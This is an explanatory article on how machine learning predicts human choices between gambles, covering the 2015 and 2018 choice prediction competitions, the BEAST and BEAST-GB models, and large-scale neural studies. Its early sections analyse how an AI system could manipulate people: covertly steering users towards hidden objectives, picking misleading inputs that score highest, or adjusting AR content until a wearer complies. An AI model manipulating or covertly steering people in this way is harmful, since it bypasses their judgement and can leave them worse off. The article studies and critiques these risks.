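# How well machine learning predicts human decisions, and what that implies about manipulation

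## What it means to predict a choice and to manipulate one

Choice prediction means using statistical models to forecast what people will decide. Researchers record many people's decisions in tasks ranging from small gambles to whole psychology experiments, then fit a model to some of the data and test it on the rest. The older models are short formulas that psychologists and economists wrote by hand. Machine-learning systems work out their own rules from the data, and in several studies they have predicted choices more accurately than these formulas.

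*Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, warns that systems that can predict human behaviour can also use what they learn about belief and judgement to persuade people, and potentially to manipulate them. To judge whether a system that predicts choices well can also manipulate people, a reader needs to know how researchers score predictions and what they count as manipulation.

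### One gamble, two questions

In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues gave 125 students at two Israeli universities a choice between 7 shekels for certain and a gamble that paid 50 shekels half the time and lost 1 shekel otherwise. Each student chose five times before seeing any outcome, and 71% of the choices were for the gamble.

An aggregate prediction is a forecast of that 71%. An individual prediction, a forecast of what one particular student will do, is a different task. A share of about 70% could come from a population in which each person has a 70% chance of taking the gamble every time, or from one in which 70% of people always take it and the rest never do. The aggregate forecast is the same for both, but a person's past choices help predict their next one only in the second population, where they predict it perfectly.

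The real students were closer to the fixed types. Across all the problems in the experiment, they repeated their previous choice 87% of the time before they saw any outcomes. BEAST, the model that Erev and colleagues built on these data, forecast the shares well but predicted a repetition rate below 65%. Its simulated people make new random draws before every choice. Fixing some of those draws for the whole experiment would make each simulated person more consistent without changing the shares, so a good score on shares is weak evidence that a model predicts individuals correctly.

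That consistency appears when a person faces the same problem again, and it carries over poorly to new problems. Students' loss aversion had a correlation of only 0.07 with their caution in another classic gamble, the St Petersburg game. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a tournament to predict the choices of 30 particular people on problems for which the entrants had no record of those people's choices. None of the twelve entries did better than predicting that each person would behave like the average person.

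### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for predicted shares is the mean squared error (MSE), the average over all problems of the squared gap between the predicted and actual share. If a model predicts that 60% of people will take the gamble and 70% do, the gap is 0.10 and its square is 0.01. An MSE of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a typical miss of about ten percentage points.

A model can repeat answers that were in its training data. Researchers therefore keep some of the data out of training and score the model only on this held-out data. They may hold out people, choice problems or entire experiments, and the test gets harder in roughly that order. An out-of-distribution test uses a kind of task or person that was absent from the training data.

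Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, fitted several models of learning to 30 randomly generated two-player games and then tested them on ten new ones. A model with five adjustable parameters fitted the 30 games best, with a mean squared error of 0.0211 against 0.0223 for a simpler model with two. On the new games, the five-parameter model did worse than the simpler one, with an error of 0.0284 against 0.0274, because its extra parameters had fitted chance features of the first 30 games.

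For single choices, researchers often use the negative log-likelihood (NLL). The model assigns a probability to each option, and its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person took. Suppose 70% of people take the gamble and the model assigns exactly 70% to taking it. The penalty is −ln 0.7, or 0.357, for each person who takes the gamble and −ln 0.3, or 1.204, for each person who refuses. The average is about 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). No model can do better without information about the particular person. A model with no information, which assigns 50% to each option, scores 0.693.

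Accuracy, the percentage of choices guessed correctly, has a limit here too. The best policy, guessing "gamble" every time, is right 70% of the time. Even a perfect model of this population therefore gets three choices in ten wrong, a limit known as the noise ceiling. Accuracy also doesn't penalize overconfidence. A model that gives the gamble a 99% chance has the same 70% accuracy as the perfect model, but its NLL is about 1.39, twice that of a model that gives each option a 50% chance.

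None of these numbers tells a newcomer whether a model is any use. Erev, Roth and colleagues proposed a more intuitive measure, the equivalent number of observations (ENO). It is the number of people one would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person as well as the model does:

ENO = S² / (M − S²)

S² is the variance between people who face the same problem. M is the model's mean squared error against individual people's choices, which makes it larger than an MSE computed on shares. The formula comes from comparing the model with a forecast that uses the average choice of m people. That forecast has an expected squared error of S² + S²/m for the next person's choice. The first term comes from the next person's departure from the true mean, and the second from estimating that mean from m people. Setting this sum equal to M and solving for m gives the ENO.

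In the 70% example, S² for single choices is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that forecasts 60% has an M of 0.22 and an ENO of 0.21/0.01 = 21. If 95% of people took the gamble instead, S² would be 0.0475, and the same ten-point miss would give an ENO below 5. When nearly everyone agrees, observing a few people is already very informative, so a good model adds little. ENO therefore depends on the data as well as the model, and comparing ENOs across datasets can be misleading.

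In the two-player games, the simple learning model had an M of 0.03290 over the first hundred rounds. S² was 0.03204, so the model's ENO was about 37. The game-theoretic equilibrium, the textbook solution for perfectly rational players, had an ENO below 1, meaning that it predicted play less accurately than observations of a single pair of players did.

### Formulas and learned functions

The oldest rule for choosing between gambles is to compare their expected values. The students' gamble is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 1 = 24.5 shekels on average and the safe option is worth 7, yet 29% of choices were for the safe option.

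Expected utility theory allows for that. It replaces each sum of money x with its utility u(x), its worth to the chooser, and assumes that people pick the option with the highest probability-weighted total, Σ p·u(x). If each extra shekel adds less utility than the one before, caution can be reasonable. But some patterns in people's choices are inconsistent with the theory. In a classic study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, only 20% of participants preferred an 80% chance of 4000 to a certain 3000, while 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4000 to a 25% chance of 3000. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four. This divides both expected utilities by four, so the same option should remain better.

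In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. A gain of x has the value x^α, and a loss of x has the value −λx^α, with λ usually above 1. People also distort probabilities, typically giving rare events too much weight. A further formula turns the difference in value between two options into a probability of choosing each.

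Prospect theory can forecast choices as well as explain them, and its forecasts can be checked. Plonsky and colleagues fitted a version of it to choices that students made before seeing any outcomes. With their fitted values (α = 0.91, λ = 1.14 and three others), the formula predicts that about 92% of the students would choose a gamble between winning 50 and losing 1 over a certain gain of 7, but only 71% did.

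A neural network starts from much weaker assumptions. In *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths describe prediction as learning a function that takes a description of a choice problem and returns the probability of each option. In prospect theory, a researcher fixes the shape of that function and fits only a few numbers to the data. A network has many weights, which can produce a vast range of shapes, and training adjusts the weights until the error on the recorded choices is small. A network therefore needs far more data, and the result may be hard to interpret. Reichman and colleagues argue that turning an accurate model into an understandable one of similar accuracy can sometimes be computationally intractable.

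### Manipulation and its neighbours

Someone who wants the student to take the gamble could try to bring that about in several ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), offers a way to sort them. The paper uses "persuasion" as the general word for influence aimed at changing a belief or a behaviour.

Rational persuasion openly offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh and reject, as when a friend points out that the gamble is worth 24.5 on average. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias. A seller might tell vivid stories about past winners and start a ten-second countdown. Deception is manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief, for example by claiming that the coin is loaded towards the 50.

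Nudging and coercion are related to manipulation but distinct from it. A nudge changes how the options are presented, for example by having the gamble preselected on the screen. Coercion forcibly narrows the options, for example when the experimenter refuses to pay anyone who chooses the 7.

All five could end in the same choice, so we can't tell from a change in behaviour which one produced it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative tactics, and persuasive efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions move compared with a baseline. They call the second measure "persuasive" because honest arguments may have caused some of the change.

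The two measures are proxies for two kinds of harm. The countdown causes process harm because it bypasses the student's judgement, even if the gamble is the better option and the student ends up richer. Outcome harm occurs only when the influence succeeds and leaves the person worse off. Akbulut and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by outcomes. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

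*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that discloses manipulative tactics to users, instead defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. The two definitions classify some cases differently. A salesman who exploits a known bias but whose aim is obvious is manipulating under the DeepMind definition but not under this one. A chatbot that secretly promotes one bank, using only true and relevant facts, is engaged in covert steering. It is harder to classify under the DeepMind definition, because it lacks the openness that rational persuasion requires but doesn't obviously damage anyone's reasoning.

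Steering means choosing what a person sees or receives in order to move their choices towards a target. The term is more neutral than "manipulation" and covers honest incentives as well as tricks.

### From forecasting to steering

The argument linking prediction to manipulation starts with a model f(x) that forecasts the probability that a person will do what an influencer wants after receiving input x, which might be a price, a picture or a whole conversation. Anyone who has f can score candidate inputs and send the person the one with the highest score. They do not need to know why an input works, so they can use an uninterpretable network. Unless someone restricts the candidates, this search would select a misleading sentence that scores 0.81 over a true one that scores 0.80.

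*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that, with enough personal data, algorithms can target individuals or small groups with the kind of input likely to influence them. The students' gambles are a harmless example. When the safe option rose from 7 to 30 shekels, the share taking the same gamble fell from 71% to 23%, so an experimenter who could forecast both numbers could pick the offer that made the choice they wanted more likely.

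However, predicting people's choices well doesn't establish that a model can influence them, for two reasons. The first is that what people do unprompted can differ from what they do when someone tries to influence them. The gamble experiments varied the payoffs but included no countdowns or sales talk, so a model can learn from them how payoffs affect choices, but not how those tactics do.

Small changes in procedure can affect people's choices in ways that their unprompted choices don't reveal. Offered a certain 3 or an 80% chance of 4, the students in *From Anomalies to Forecasts* took the gamble 42% of the time at first. Once they began to see what both options had paid after each choice, the share rose, reaching 65% in the last five of their 25 choices. Rewording an even bet of 50 as a game to accept or reject barely mattered, since 34% took it in the standard wording and 36% in the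 new one. A model fitted only to first choices in the standard wording could forecast the 42% and the 34% exactly without showing which intervention had the larger effect, and people can also be easy to predict because no intervention changes their choices.

The other gap comes from the search itself. Test scores measure a model's average error on ordinary problems, but a search for the most effective input selects extreme forecasts, and a forecast may be extreme because it is wrong. Suppose there are a thousand offers, each of which half of all people would accept, and a model whose errors are independent and typically about ten percentage points. Its highest forecast will be around 82%, but an influencer who picks that offer will still get only 50% acceptance.

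A model can make such errors even when its overall score is good. BEAST's forecasts correlated at 0.95 with the students' choices on 60 held-out problems, but it missed badly on a few. One of these offered a choice between a certain 5 and a gamble with unstated odds, which would either lose 9 or pay one of four prizes between 92 and 106. The model that later outperformed BEAST added an aversion to complicated gambles with a wide range of payoffs. A designer who relied on BEAST to find the most tempting gamble could easily have chosen one of that kind.

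A manipulator that can observe how a person reacts can make up for poor predictions. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes manipulation as a control problem in which the AI is like a thermostat and the person is like the house it heats. The system observes the wearer's reactions through sensors in a pair of glasses, and it keeps adjusting what the wearer sees and hears until the wearer does what a sponsor wants. Just as a thermostat doesn't need an accurate model of the house, such a system could start with a poor prediction and correct it as it went. Its score on held-out choices would then be a poor guide to its influence.

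## The choice prediction competitions of 2015 and 2018

BEAST's forecasts for 60 held-out problems were part of CPC15, an open competition in 2015 in which the model's developers invited others to beat it. A larger competition, CPC18, followed in 2018. Together, the two competitions received 45 entries forecasting how groups of people would choose between gambles.

### How a competition works

The organisers run an experiment on many choice problems and publish the results, along with their own baseline model. Other researchers fit models to those results. The organisers then run a second experiment on new problems of the same general kind, and the model that predicts its results with the lowest mean squared error wins.

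In CPC18, entrants had to submit working code by 24 July 2018. The code had to take 12 features of a problem, such as its payoffs and probabilities, and return a forecast. The organisers published the 60 test problems a day later, and the entrants ran their code on them and sent back the forecasts. The organisers revealed what people had chosen only after receiving the forecasts. They also reran the code of the top ten entries to check that it produced the reported forecasts.

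Fitting old data is much easier than predicting new data. Erev and colleagues point out that there are so many possible mental processes, and ways to combine them, that it isn't very hard to find a combination that fits all the known anomalies. Holding out data helps, but a researcher can still adjust the model after seeing the held-out score, or compare it only with weak rivals. In a competition, other researchers choose to enter their own models, and nobody can adjust a model after seeing the answers. Erev and colleagues organised CPC15 partly in response to the economist Alvin Roth, who once suggested that anyone who publishes an explanation of a choice anomaly should print a toll-free phone number and answer questions about when the explanation applies.

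### The problems

Erev and colleagues began with 14 anomalies from earlier research. These included the four patterns that prospect theory was built to explain, the St Petersburg game, people's dislike of unknown odds (the Ellsberg paradox), and four effects that appear when people see the outcomes of repeated choices. All 14 reappeared when students faced them in a single format, though most were weaker than in the original studies. In Kahneman and Tversky's pair of problems, dividing the probabilities by four had raised the share of people choosing the gamble by 45 percentage points. In the new study, which used small real payoffs, the share rose by 19 points, from 42% to 61%.

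Feedback weakened or reversed many of the effects. Initially, 39% of students chose a 5% chance of 20 over a certain 1, but only 29% did so in the last five of their 25 choices. The students came to give rare events too little weight, whereas in prospect theory people give them too much.

Another effect concerns regret. Suppose a coin toss decides the payoffs, and option A pays 6 on heads. By the end of the experiment, 84% of students preferred 9 on tails to option A, and 98% preferred 8 on heads to option A. The 8 on heads is worth less on average than the 9 on tails (4 against 4.5), but it never pays less than option A would have on the same toss.

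CPC15 had 90 training problems and 60 test problems. CPC18 combined these 150 with 60 new ones for a training set of 210, and added 60 more for the test. Across the 270 problems, 926 people, mostly students in Haifa and Jerusalem, made 694,500 choices. The public training file, *Calibration Data for Choice Prediction Competition 2018 (CPC18)*, contains 510,750 of them. Each person faced 30 problems and chose 25 times in each, without feedback for the first five choices. After that, the screen showed what both options had paid. Some gambles had up to ten possible payoffs, and some had unstated odds. Entrants had to make five forecasts per problem, one for the share of people choosing option B in each block of five choices.

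### BEAST, step by step

BEAST is short for "best estimate and sampling tools". It simulates several thousand people, each with slightly different settings, and its forecast is the share of them who choose an option. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* sets out the rule that each simulated person follows. With the options in reverse order, the person takes option B if

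[BEV(B) − BEV(A)] + [ST(B) − ST(A)] + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of an option's expected value, ST is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines, and e is random noise.

Suppose a person chooses between a certain 3 (option A) and an 80% chance of 4 (option B). When the odds are stated, the best estimate of an option's value is its expected value. Option B's expected value is 3.2, so it starts 0.2 ahead of option A.

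Next, the simulated person imagines between one and three outcomes, using one of four sampling tools.

| Sampling tool | How it works | Effect in this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Draws outcomes with their stated probabilities | The gamble is 1 ahead in 80% of draws and 3 behind in 20% |
| Equal weighting | Treats every possible payoff as equally likely | The gamble is 1 ahead in half of draws and 3 behind in the other half |
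| Sign | Treats all gains as alike | The gamble ties in 80% of draws and is behind in 20% |
| Contingent pessimism | Looks at the worst payoffs, under certain conditions | The gamble is always 3 behind |

The unbiased tool produces sensitivity to regret, because in a small sample the option that does better most of the time usually comes out ahead, even if it occasionally does much worse. Small samples also explain why people neglect rare events, since three unbiased draws from a gamble with a 5% chance of paying 20 will miss the 20 about 86% of the time.

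Finally, BEAST adds the noise. With the parameter values in *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), each simulated person's noise has a standard deviation between 0 and 7, which is large compared with the payoffs in this problem. For a simulated person with a standard deviation of 3 who imagines a single outcome, the total before noise is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 if that outcome is 4, and the person takes the gamble about 66% of the time. If the outcome is 0, the total is 0.2 − 3 = −2.8, and the person takes the gamble 18% of the time. On average over the possible draws, this person takes the gamble 56% of the time with the unbiased tool, 42% with equal weighting and 18% with pessimism.

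The real students took this gamble more often once they saw outcomes. BEAST can explain the rise because feedback makes its simulated people more sensitive to regret, and the unbiased tool favours this gamble the most.

So much noise would make the forecasts less accurate for easy problems. When Erev and colleagues offered students a choice between a guaranteed 2 and a guaranteed 3, every student ended up taking the 3. BEAST therefore reduces the noise when one option is clearly at least as good as the other in every respect.

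This procedure does not transform payoffs or probabilities the way prospect theory does. CPC15 drew 25 entries, including three versions of prospect theory, seven models that relied mainly on statistical methods such as machine learning, and 14 that resembled BEAST. Variants of BEAST took the top 12 places. The winners, Doron Cohen and Oded Cohen, received co-authorship of the paper as their prize.

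### Insights, foresights and the winning hybrid

Machine learning did better in CPC18, with help from BEAST. Plonsky and colleagues, who organised that competition, distinguish two ways of giving a learning algorithm behavioural theory. One is to supply an "insight", which is a single tendency, such as pessimism, expressed as a number that describes the problem. The other is to supply a "foresight", which is the forecast of a whole theory.

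For the choice between a certain 3 and an 80% chance of 4, the insights include these numbers:

- The gamble's worst payoff is 3 lower, which matters to a pessimist.
- Its chance of beating the safe option is 0.6 higher than its chance of losing to it (0.8 − 0.2), which matters to someone who wants to avoid regret.
- Its average would be 1 lower if all payoffs were equally likely.

The foresight is the share of simulated people that BEAST expects to take the gamble.

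The foresight might be redundant, since a good algorithm should combine the insights better than a researcher can. Plonsky and colleagues cite an old study in which pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease. A statistical formula that used the features the pathologists had picked out predicted survival far better than the pathologists' own overall predictions did, and adding those predictions to the formula did not always help.

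The winning entry, BEAST-GB, used both. David Bourgin, Joshua Peterson, Daniel Reichman, Thomas Griffiths and Stuart Russell built it using the inputs of Psychological Forest, a hybrid model that the organisers had published as a baseline. The inputs were 14 plain descriptions of the problem and its stage, 16 insights and BEAST's forecast. "GB" stands for gradient boosting, a method that builds a forecast from many small decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs and outputs a number. The algorithm starts with a constant forecast, fits a tree to the errors, adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the forecast, and repeats this with the remaining errors. BEAST-GB used 978 trees, each with at most three tests in a row, and added about 1% of each tree's output.

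When Plonsky and colleagues removed either the insights or the foresight and retrained the model, its forecasts for the test problems got worse. With only 210 problems to learn from, the algorithm evidently could not rebuild BEAST from its parts.

### What the 2018 results support

Forty-six teams registered for the main track, and 20 models were submitted by the deadline. BEAST-GB came first, with an ENO (equivalent number of observations) of 23.7. A modified version of BEAST with no machine learning came second, with an ENO of 22.7. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with an ENO of 15.2.

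The two leading models were almost equally accurate, with mean squared errors of 0.0057 and 0.0059, so both typically missed by about seven and a half percentage points. To see how far the ranking depended on luck, the organisers redrew the 60 test problems at random 10,000 times, and the runner-up beat the winner in about 40% of the redraws. In their original analysis, 14 entries did not predict significantly worse than the winner. In a later version with a one-sided test, the number was 11. BEAST-GB's forecasts had a correlation of 0.963 with those of BEAST itself, so the 978 trees mostly made small corrections to a theory that already predicted well.

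The competition is better evidence for using theory than for using machine learning, though only one entry used no theory, which limits the comparison. Four entries that used theory ranked below that entry. The top models all used BEAST in particular. All seven hybrids took its forecasts, or those of a close variant, as an input.

Plonsky and colleagues then compared BEAST with older theories on the kind of problem prospect theory was designed for, choices with stated odds and no feedback. They fitted the older theories to 182 such problems and tested all the theories on 48 others, while BEAST kept settings fitted to a wider range of problems. BEAST had an ENO of 15.24, compared with 7.24 for a version of prospect theory that allows for random variation in choice. Using each theory's forecast as an input to a machine-learning model raised these figures only slightly, to 16.75 and 7.57. The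 gain was much larger for a version of prospect theory that predicts everyone will pick the option with the higher value. Its ENO rose from 0.97 to 6.13, because the algorithm could learn how often people actually pick that option.

This kind of correction matters more when a theory is applied to unfamiliar experiments. Plonsky and colleagues analysed 15 experiments from a collection by He, Analytis and Bhatia, all on simple gambles with at most two payoffs and no feedback. With its original settings, BEAST captured 36% of the predictable variation in people's choices, while the best version of prospect theory, which had the advantage of being fitted to these experiments, captured 93.8%. BEAST gives a fixed and fairly heavy weight to expected value, and people in many of these experiments paid little attention to it. But BEAST still ranked the gambles in roughly the right order of popularity,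 so BEAST-GB could use its trees to correct the forecasts, and it captured 94.8%.

BEAST-GB also predicted choices well in experiments it had not been trained on. When it was trained on 14 of the experiments and tested on the remaining one, it captured 85.3% of the predictable variation on average. For problems that appeared in more than one experiment, the researchers compared the model with simply assuming that people in a new experiment would choose as people had in an old one. The model's mean squared error was 10% lower. Copying the choices of one sample of people also copies that sample's peculiarities, which a model trained on many experiments can smooth out.

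In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the journal version of this work, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) argue that theory is useful to a learning algorithm even when data are plentiful and even when the theory alone predicts badly. This is a broader claim than the competition alone could support. They also report that BEAST-GB outperformed neural networks trained on thousands of gambles. All of this evidence concerns choices between gambles described by a few numbers.

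### Thirty particular people

CPC18 had a separate track for predicting individuals' choices. The organisers picked 30 people at random and removed each person's choices in five problems. Entrants could see each person's 625 choices in 25 other problems, and how at least 90 other people had behaved in the five missing ones.

That personal history gave the entrants no measurable advantage. The winners, Evan Carter and James Cavanagh, ignored it and forecast that each person would choose as other people had in the same problem. Their method differed from the organisers' simple average only in using a selected part of the training data, and it did very slightly worse, with a mean squared error of 0.09405 against 0.09399. The runner-up used a version of BEAST for people whose earlier choices resembled the model's forecasts and the average for everyone else, and scored 0.09415.

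An error of 0.094 corresponds to a typical miss of about 31 percentage points, roughly four times the typical miss for population shares. The miss is larger because an average that fits a group can be badly wrong about each person in it.

The track also shows why a blind test is useful. In a survey after the competition, five of the 19 people who had tried to build a model for it said they had beaten the baselines, but no entry beat the average on the test data. *PsychFM* (2020), a later attempt at the same task, describes factorization machines as the state of the art. These come from recommender systems, which guess a user's tastes from those of other users. The organisers had tried one, and it scored 0.0963, worse than the average.

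The test covered 30 people and 150 missing person-and-problem pairs, which was too small to rule out modest gains from personal data. But it provides no evidence that a model that predicts a group's choices well can also tailor an offer to one person in that group.

### Choices described in words

People trying to persuade others seldom give them exact odds. Marantz and Plonsky, in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), tested whether the same methods work when words replace the numbers. To create the 1,000 choice problems in their dataset, TextualChoices-1K, they had a language model rewrite numerical gambles as short descriptions without specific payoffs or probabilities. About 31 people then made a single choice in each problem, and their bonuses depended on the hidden payoffs.

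In one problem, option A always paid 1, and option B paid 5 with a probability of 0.23 and 2 otherwise, so B always paid more. But in the descriptions, A had the advantage of consistency but offered no surprisingly high rewards, and B was recommended to risk-takers who enjoy the excitement of a larger possible gain. A cautious reader of these descriptions could sensibly choose A.

The theory-based methods did worse here. The researchers trained their models on 900 problems and tested them on the other 100. The most accurate was GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, after further training on these choices. Its mean squared error was 0.0121, which fell to 0.0110 when the researchers added human choices between numerical gambles to the training data. Adding artificial choices generated by BEAST, as *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) had done for numerical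 gambles, gave an error of 0.0123. The least accurate method, with an error of 0.0395, imitated BEAST-GB. It used a language model to judge each pair of descriptions on questions such as which option had the better worst case, and a tree-based model to predict the choices from those judgements.

This failure may be due more to the translation than to the theory. The method depended on a language model's guesses about what readers would infer, and Marantz and Plonsky acknowledge that some parts of BEAST are hard to express in this form. On about a thousand numerical gambles, BEAST-GB still beat the retrained GPT-4o, with an error of just over 0.009 against 0.0104.

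GPT-4o's forecasts for the descriptions were also more accurate than their measured error suggests, because the observed shares came from only 31 people per problem and are therefore uncertain. When opinion is evenly split, even a perfect forecast would have an expected squared error of 0.25/31, or about 0.008. A general language model and 900 examples were therefore enough to forecast people's average response to wording fairly accurately, without any theory of choice. The study did not test whether the model could write descriptions that would change people's choices.

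### Do competitions correct a field's habits?

In *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations and the Potential Benefit*, Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) argue that peer review kept researchers attached to prospect theory's assumptions for decades, and that open competitions can weaken such attachments.

They illustrate the problem with a game. A player, who represents an author, chooses between a safe gamble that pays 7 or 1 and a risky one that pays 20 or 0. The player has an even chance of the higher payoff if two other players, who represent reviewers, make the same choice, and no chance otherwise. If everyone plays safe, each player earns 4 on average, and anyone who switches alone gets 0. If everyone takes the risk, each earns 10 on average, and anyone who switches alone gets 1. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and in simulations, groups of three reached the top payoff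 much less often than a player acting alone. In a second version of the game, players earn their payoff whenever nobody outperforms them, as in a prediction competition, and the risky option becomes the only stable choice.

The simulations show that conformity could hold a field back, and CPC15 and CPC18 provide evidence that it did. Prospect theory assumes that people believe the stated odds and evaluate each option separately. The winning models instead assume that people act as if they doubt the description, recall similar situations and choose whatever worked best in them.

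The competitions may not settle the matter. Prospect theory did far better than the original BEAST on the 15 experiments with simpler gambles, so the ranking depends partly on which problems the organisers choose. Competitions may also lead entrants to converge on one approach. The organisers published BEAST's code as a starting point, and most of the leading entries in 2018 were modifications of it. That could mean that BEAST was right, or that adjusting a strong baseline was the safest way to place well.

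The competitions have not changed the field's habits much so far. Citations of the original prospect theory papers kept rising through at least 2025. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan attribute this mainly to the effort of learning new methods, though they grant that some researchers value prospect theory more for understanding than for prediction. They suggest that journals accept some papers on condition that the authors organise a competition. For models too complex to understand, they propose an additional contest in which judges read a one-page description of a model and try to anticipate its forecasts.

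## Neural networks trained on thousands of gambles and games

The 2018 competition did not show why learning algorithms needed BEAST. BEAST might describe people unusually well, or 210 choice problems might be too few to learn from. The five researchers who built BEAST-GB mainly blamed the shortage of data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, they tried to make up for it with artificial choices generated by a theory, and then collected human choices on a much larger scale.

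### Why the old datasets were too small

A neural network has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can fit 90 problems closely just by picking up their chance features. On the CPC15 test problems, an ordinary network given only plain descriptions of the gambles had a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.0739, a typical miss of 27 percentage points, compared with ten for the BEAST model.

Laboratory datasets are hard to extend because people differ so much. The competition organisers gave each problem to about 100 participants to get a reliable estimate of how often people chose each option. Each participant made 25 choices per problem, so every extra problem required about 2,500 more choices.

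Small datasets also make unreliable tests. When the team later drew random samples of 210 problems from its larger dataset, BEAST's error varied widely between samples. It varied much less between samples of about 6,500.

### Training on a theory's choices first

A theory can supply as many choices as a researcher wants. The team used BEAST to give a network a head start, in three steps:

1. They generated about 100,000 new problems with the procedure that had produced the CPC15 problems.
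2. They ran BEAST on all of them and trained a network to reproduce its forecasts. The result was a close copy of BEAST that further training could still change.
3. They trained this copy on the real choices from the competition. They used a thousandth of the original learning rate, which sets how far each error moves the weights, so the human data corrected the theory without erasing it.

They call what the network learns in the second step a "cognitive model prior". In statistics, a prior is an assumption made before seeing the data.

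The finished network had an error of 0.0053 on the CPC15 test problems, against 0.0070 for the best earlier hybrid. A second network, which learned from 85,000 problems and a newer version of BEAST, had an error of 0.0048 on CPC18, 16% lower than the winning entry's. Neither network needed insights built into its inputs by hand.

But these tests weren't blind. The answers were already public, and the team tried about 20,000 network configurations during the project. They warn that researchers end up tuning their models to a published test set, which was one of their reasons for collecting a new one.

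### choices13k

The new dataset, choices13k, contains 242,879 human judgments on 13,006 problems, which the team drew at random from the 100,000 artificial ones. Participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each faced 20 problems, usually with feedback, and received 75 cents plus 10% of their winnings from one problem. The team excluded anyone who chose the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time.

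About 16 people faced each problem, so the share choosing each option is much less certain than in the laboratory data. But the dataset has about 60 times as many problems as CPC18, and a network can average out the errors across similar ones.

*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that simulate human respondents, reproduces one of the problems. Machine A offers a 95% chance of winning $26 and a 5% chance of losing $1. Machine B offers a 95% chance of winning $21 and a 5% chance of winning $23. A is worth $24.65 on average and B $21.10, but B carries no risk of losing money.

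On the CPC15 data, earlier researchers got their best results with random forests, which average many decision trees. On choices13k, the best network had an error of 0.0091, compared with 0.0141 for a random forest. That network was sparse, meaning that it started with a random subset of the possible connections. During training, the algorithm repeatedly removed weak connections and added random new ones. The network had fewer than 10,000 weights, compared with about 100,000 for the best fully connected one.

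The team then varied the amount of training data to see how long the advantage of learning from BEAST first would last. With 1% of the training set, about 100 problems, the network pretrained on BEAST had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for one that started from random weights. With 4%, the pretrained network was already slightly more accurate than the random forest. The gap between the two networks shrank to 0.0003 with half of the training set, and with all of it their errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947. By then, pretraining saved training time but added almost nothing to accuracy.

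The head start also depends on the task, since Marantz and Plonsky found no benefit from it for gambles described in words.

### A ladder of networks

Every theory of choice rules out some ways of valuing gambles. Expected utility theory assumes that people don't distort probabilities, and prospect theory assumes that a gamble's value doesn't depend on the alternative. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tested how much such restrictions reduce accuracy by building a series of networks that dropped them one at a time. They used the 9,831 problems in choices13k that had stated odds and feedback, training on about 9,000 and testing on the rest.

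| Network | Value of a gamble | What the network is free to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | Σ p·u(x) | Any utility function u |
| Neural prospect theory | Σ π(p)·u(x) | Any weighting π of the probabilities as well |
| Value-based | f(payoffs, probabilities) | Any way of valuing one gamble on its own |
| Context-dependent | No separate value | Any response to the two gambles together |

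The first three networks turn the two values into a forecast with the formula

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[V(A) − V(B)]))

where η measures how consistently people choose the option with the higher value.

In the machine problem, the first network can make a loss of $1 count for more than a gain of $1. The second can also treat the 5% chance of that loss as if it were 10%. The value-based network could learn that any possible loss makes an otherwise good gamble unattractive. Only the context-dependent network could learn that the loss puts people off more when the other machine carries no risk of one.

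Peterson and colleagues report that neural expected utility predicted the majority's choice in 81.41% of the problems, neural prospect theory in 82.33%, and the context-dependent network in 84.81%. Mean squared error fell more from prospect theory to the value-based network than from expected utility to prospect theory. It fell most from the value-based network to the context-dependent network, which had an error of 0.0113, a typical miss of about 11 percentage points.

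Together, these improvements raised accuracy in predicting majority choices by 3.4 percentage points. By that measure, expected utility theory, which dates from the 18th century, already captured most of what could be predicted, provided that a neural network learned the utility curve.

The network learned a utility curve with a familiar shape, in which each extra dollar added less utility than the one before, and losses and gains had different slopes. Its weighting of probabilities was flatter than in most applications of prospect theory and gave only slightly too much weight to unlikely events. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to the wider range of problems in their data.

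### How much data the networks needed

The ranking was quite different with only as many problems as earlier experiments had. BEAST predicted best, and cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, beat the original. The modern version weights ranked outcomes and treats gains and losses separately, but it cannot predict that people will choose a gamble that is worse in every respect. With more data, the original version overtook it.

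The learned utility function outperformed every hand-written one after training on about 2,250 problems, a quarter of the data, and the learned weighting function did so after about 1,800, a fifth. Less constrained networks needed more data. The context-dependent network overtook BEAST somewhere between the few hundred problems of the older datasets and the full training set. Peterson and colleagues suggest that theories of choice may have stayed simple because researchers never had enough data to support complicated ones.

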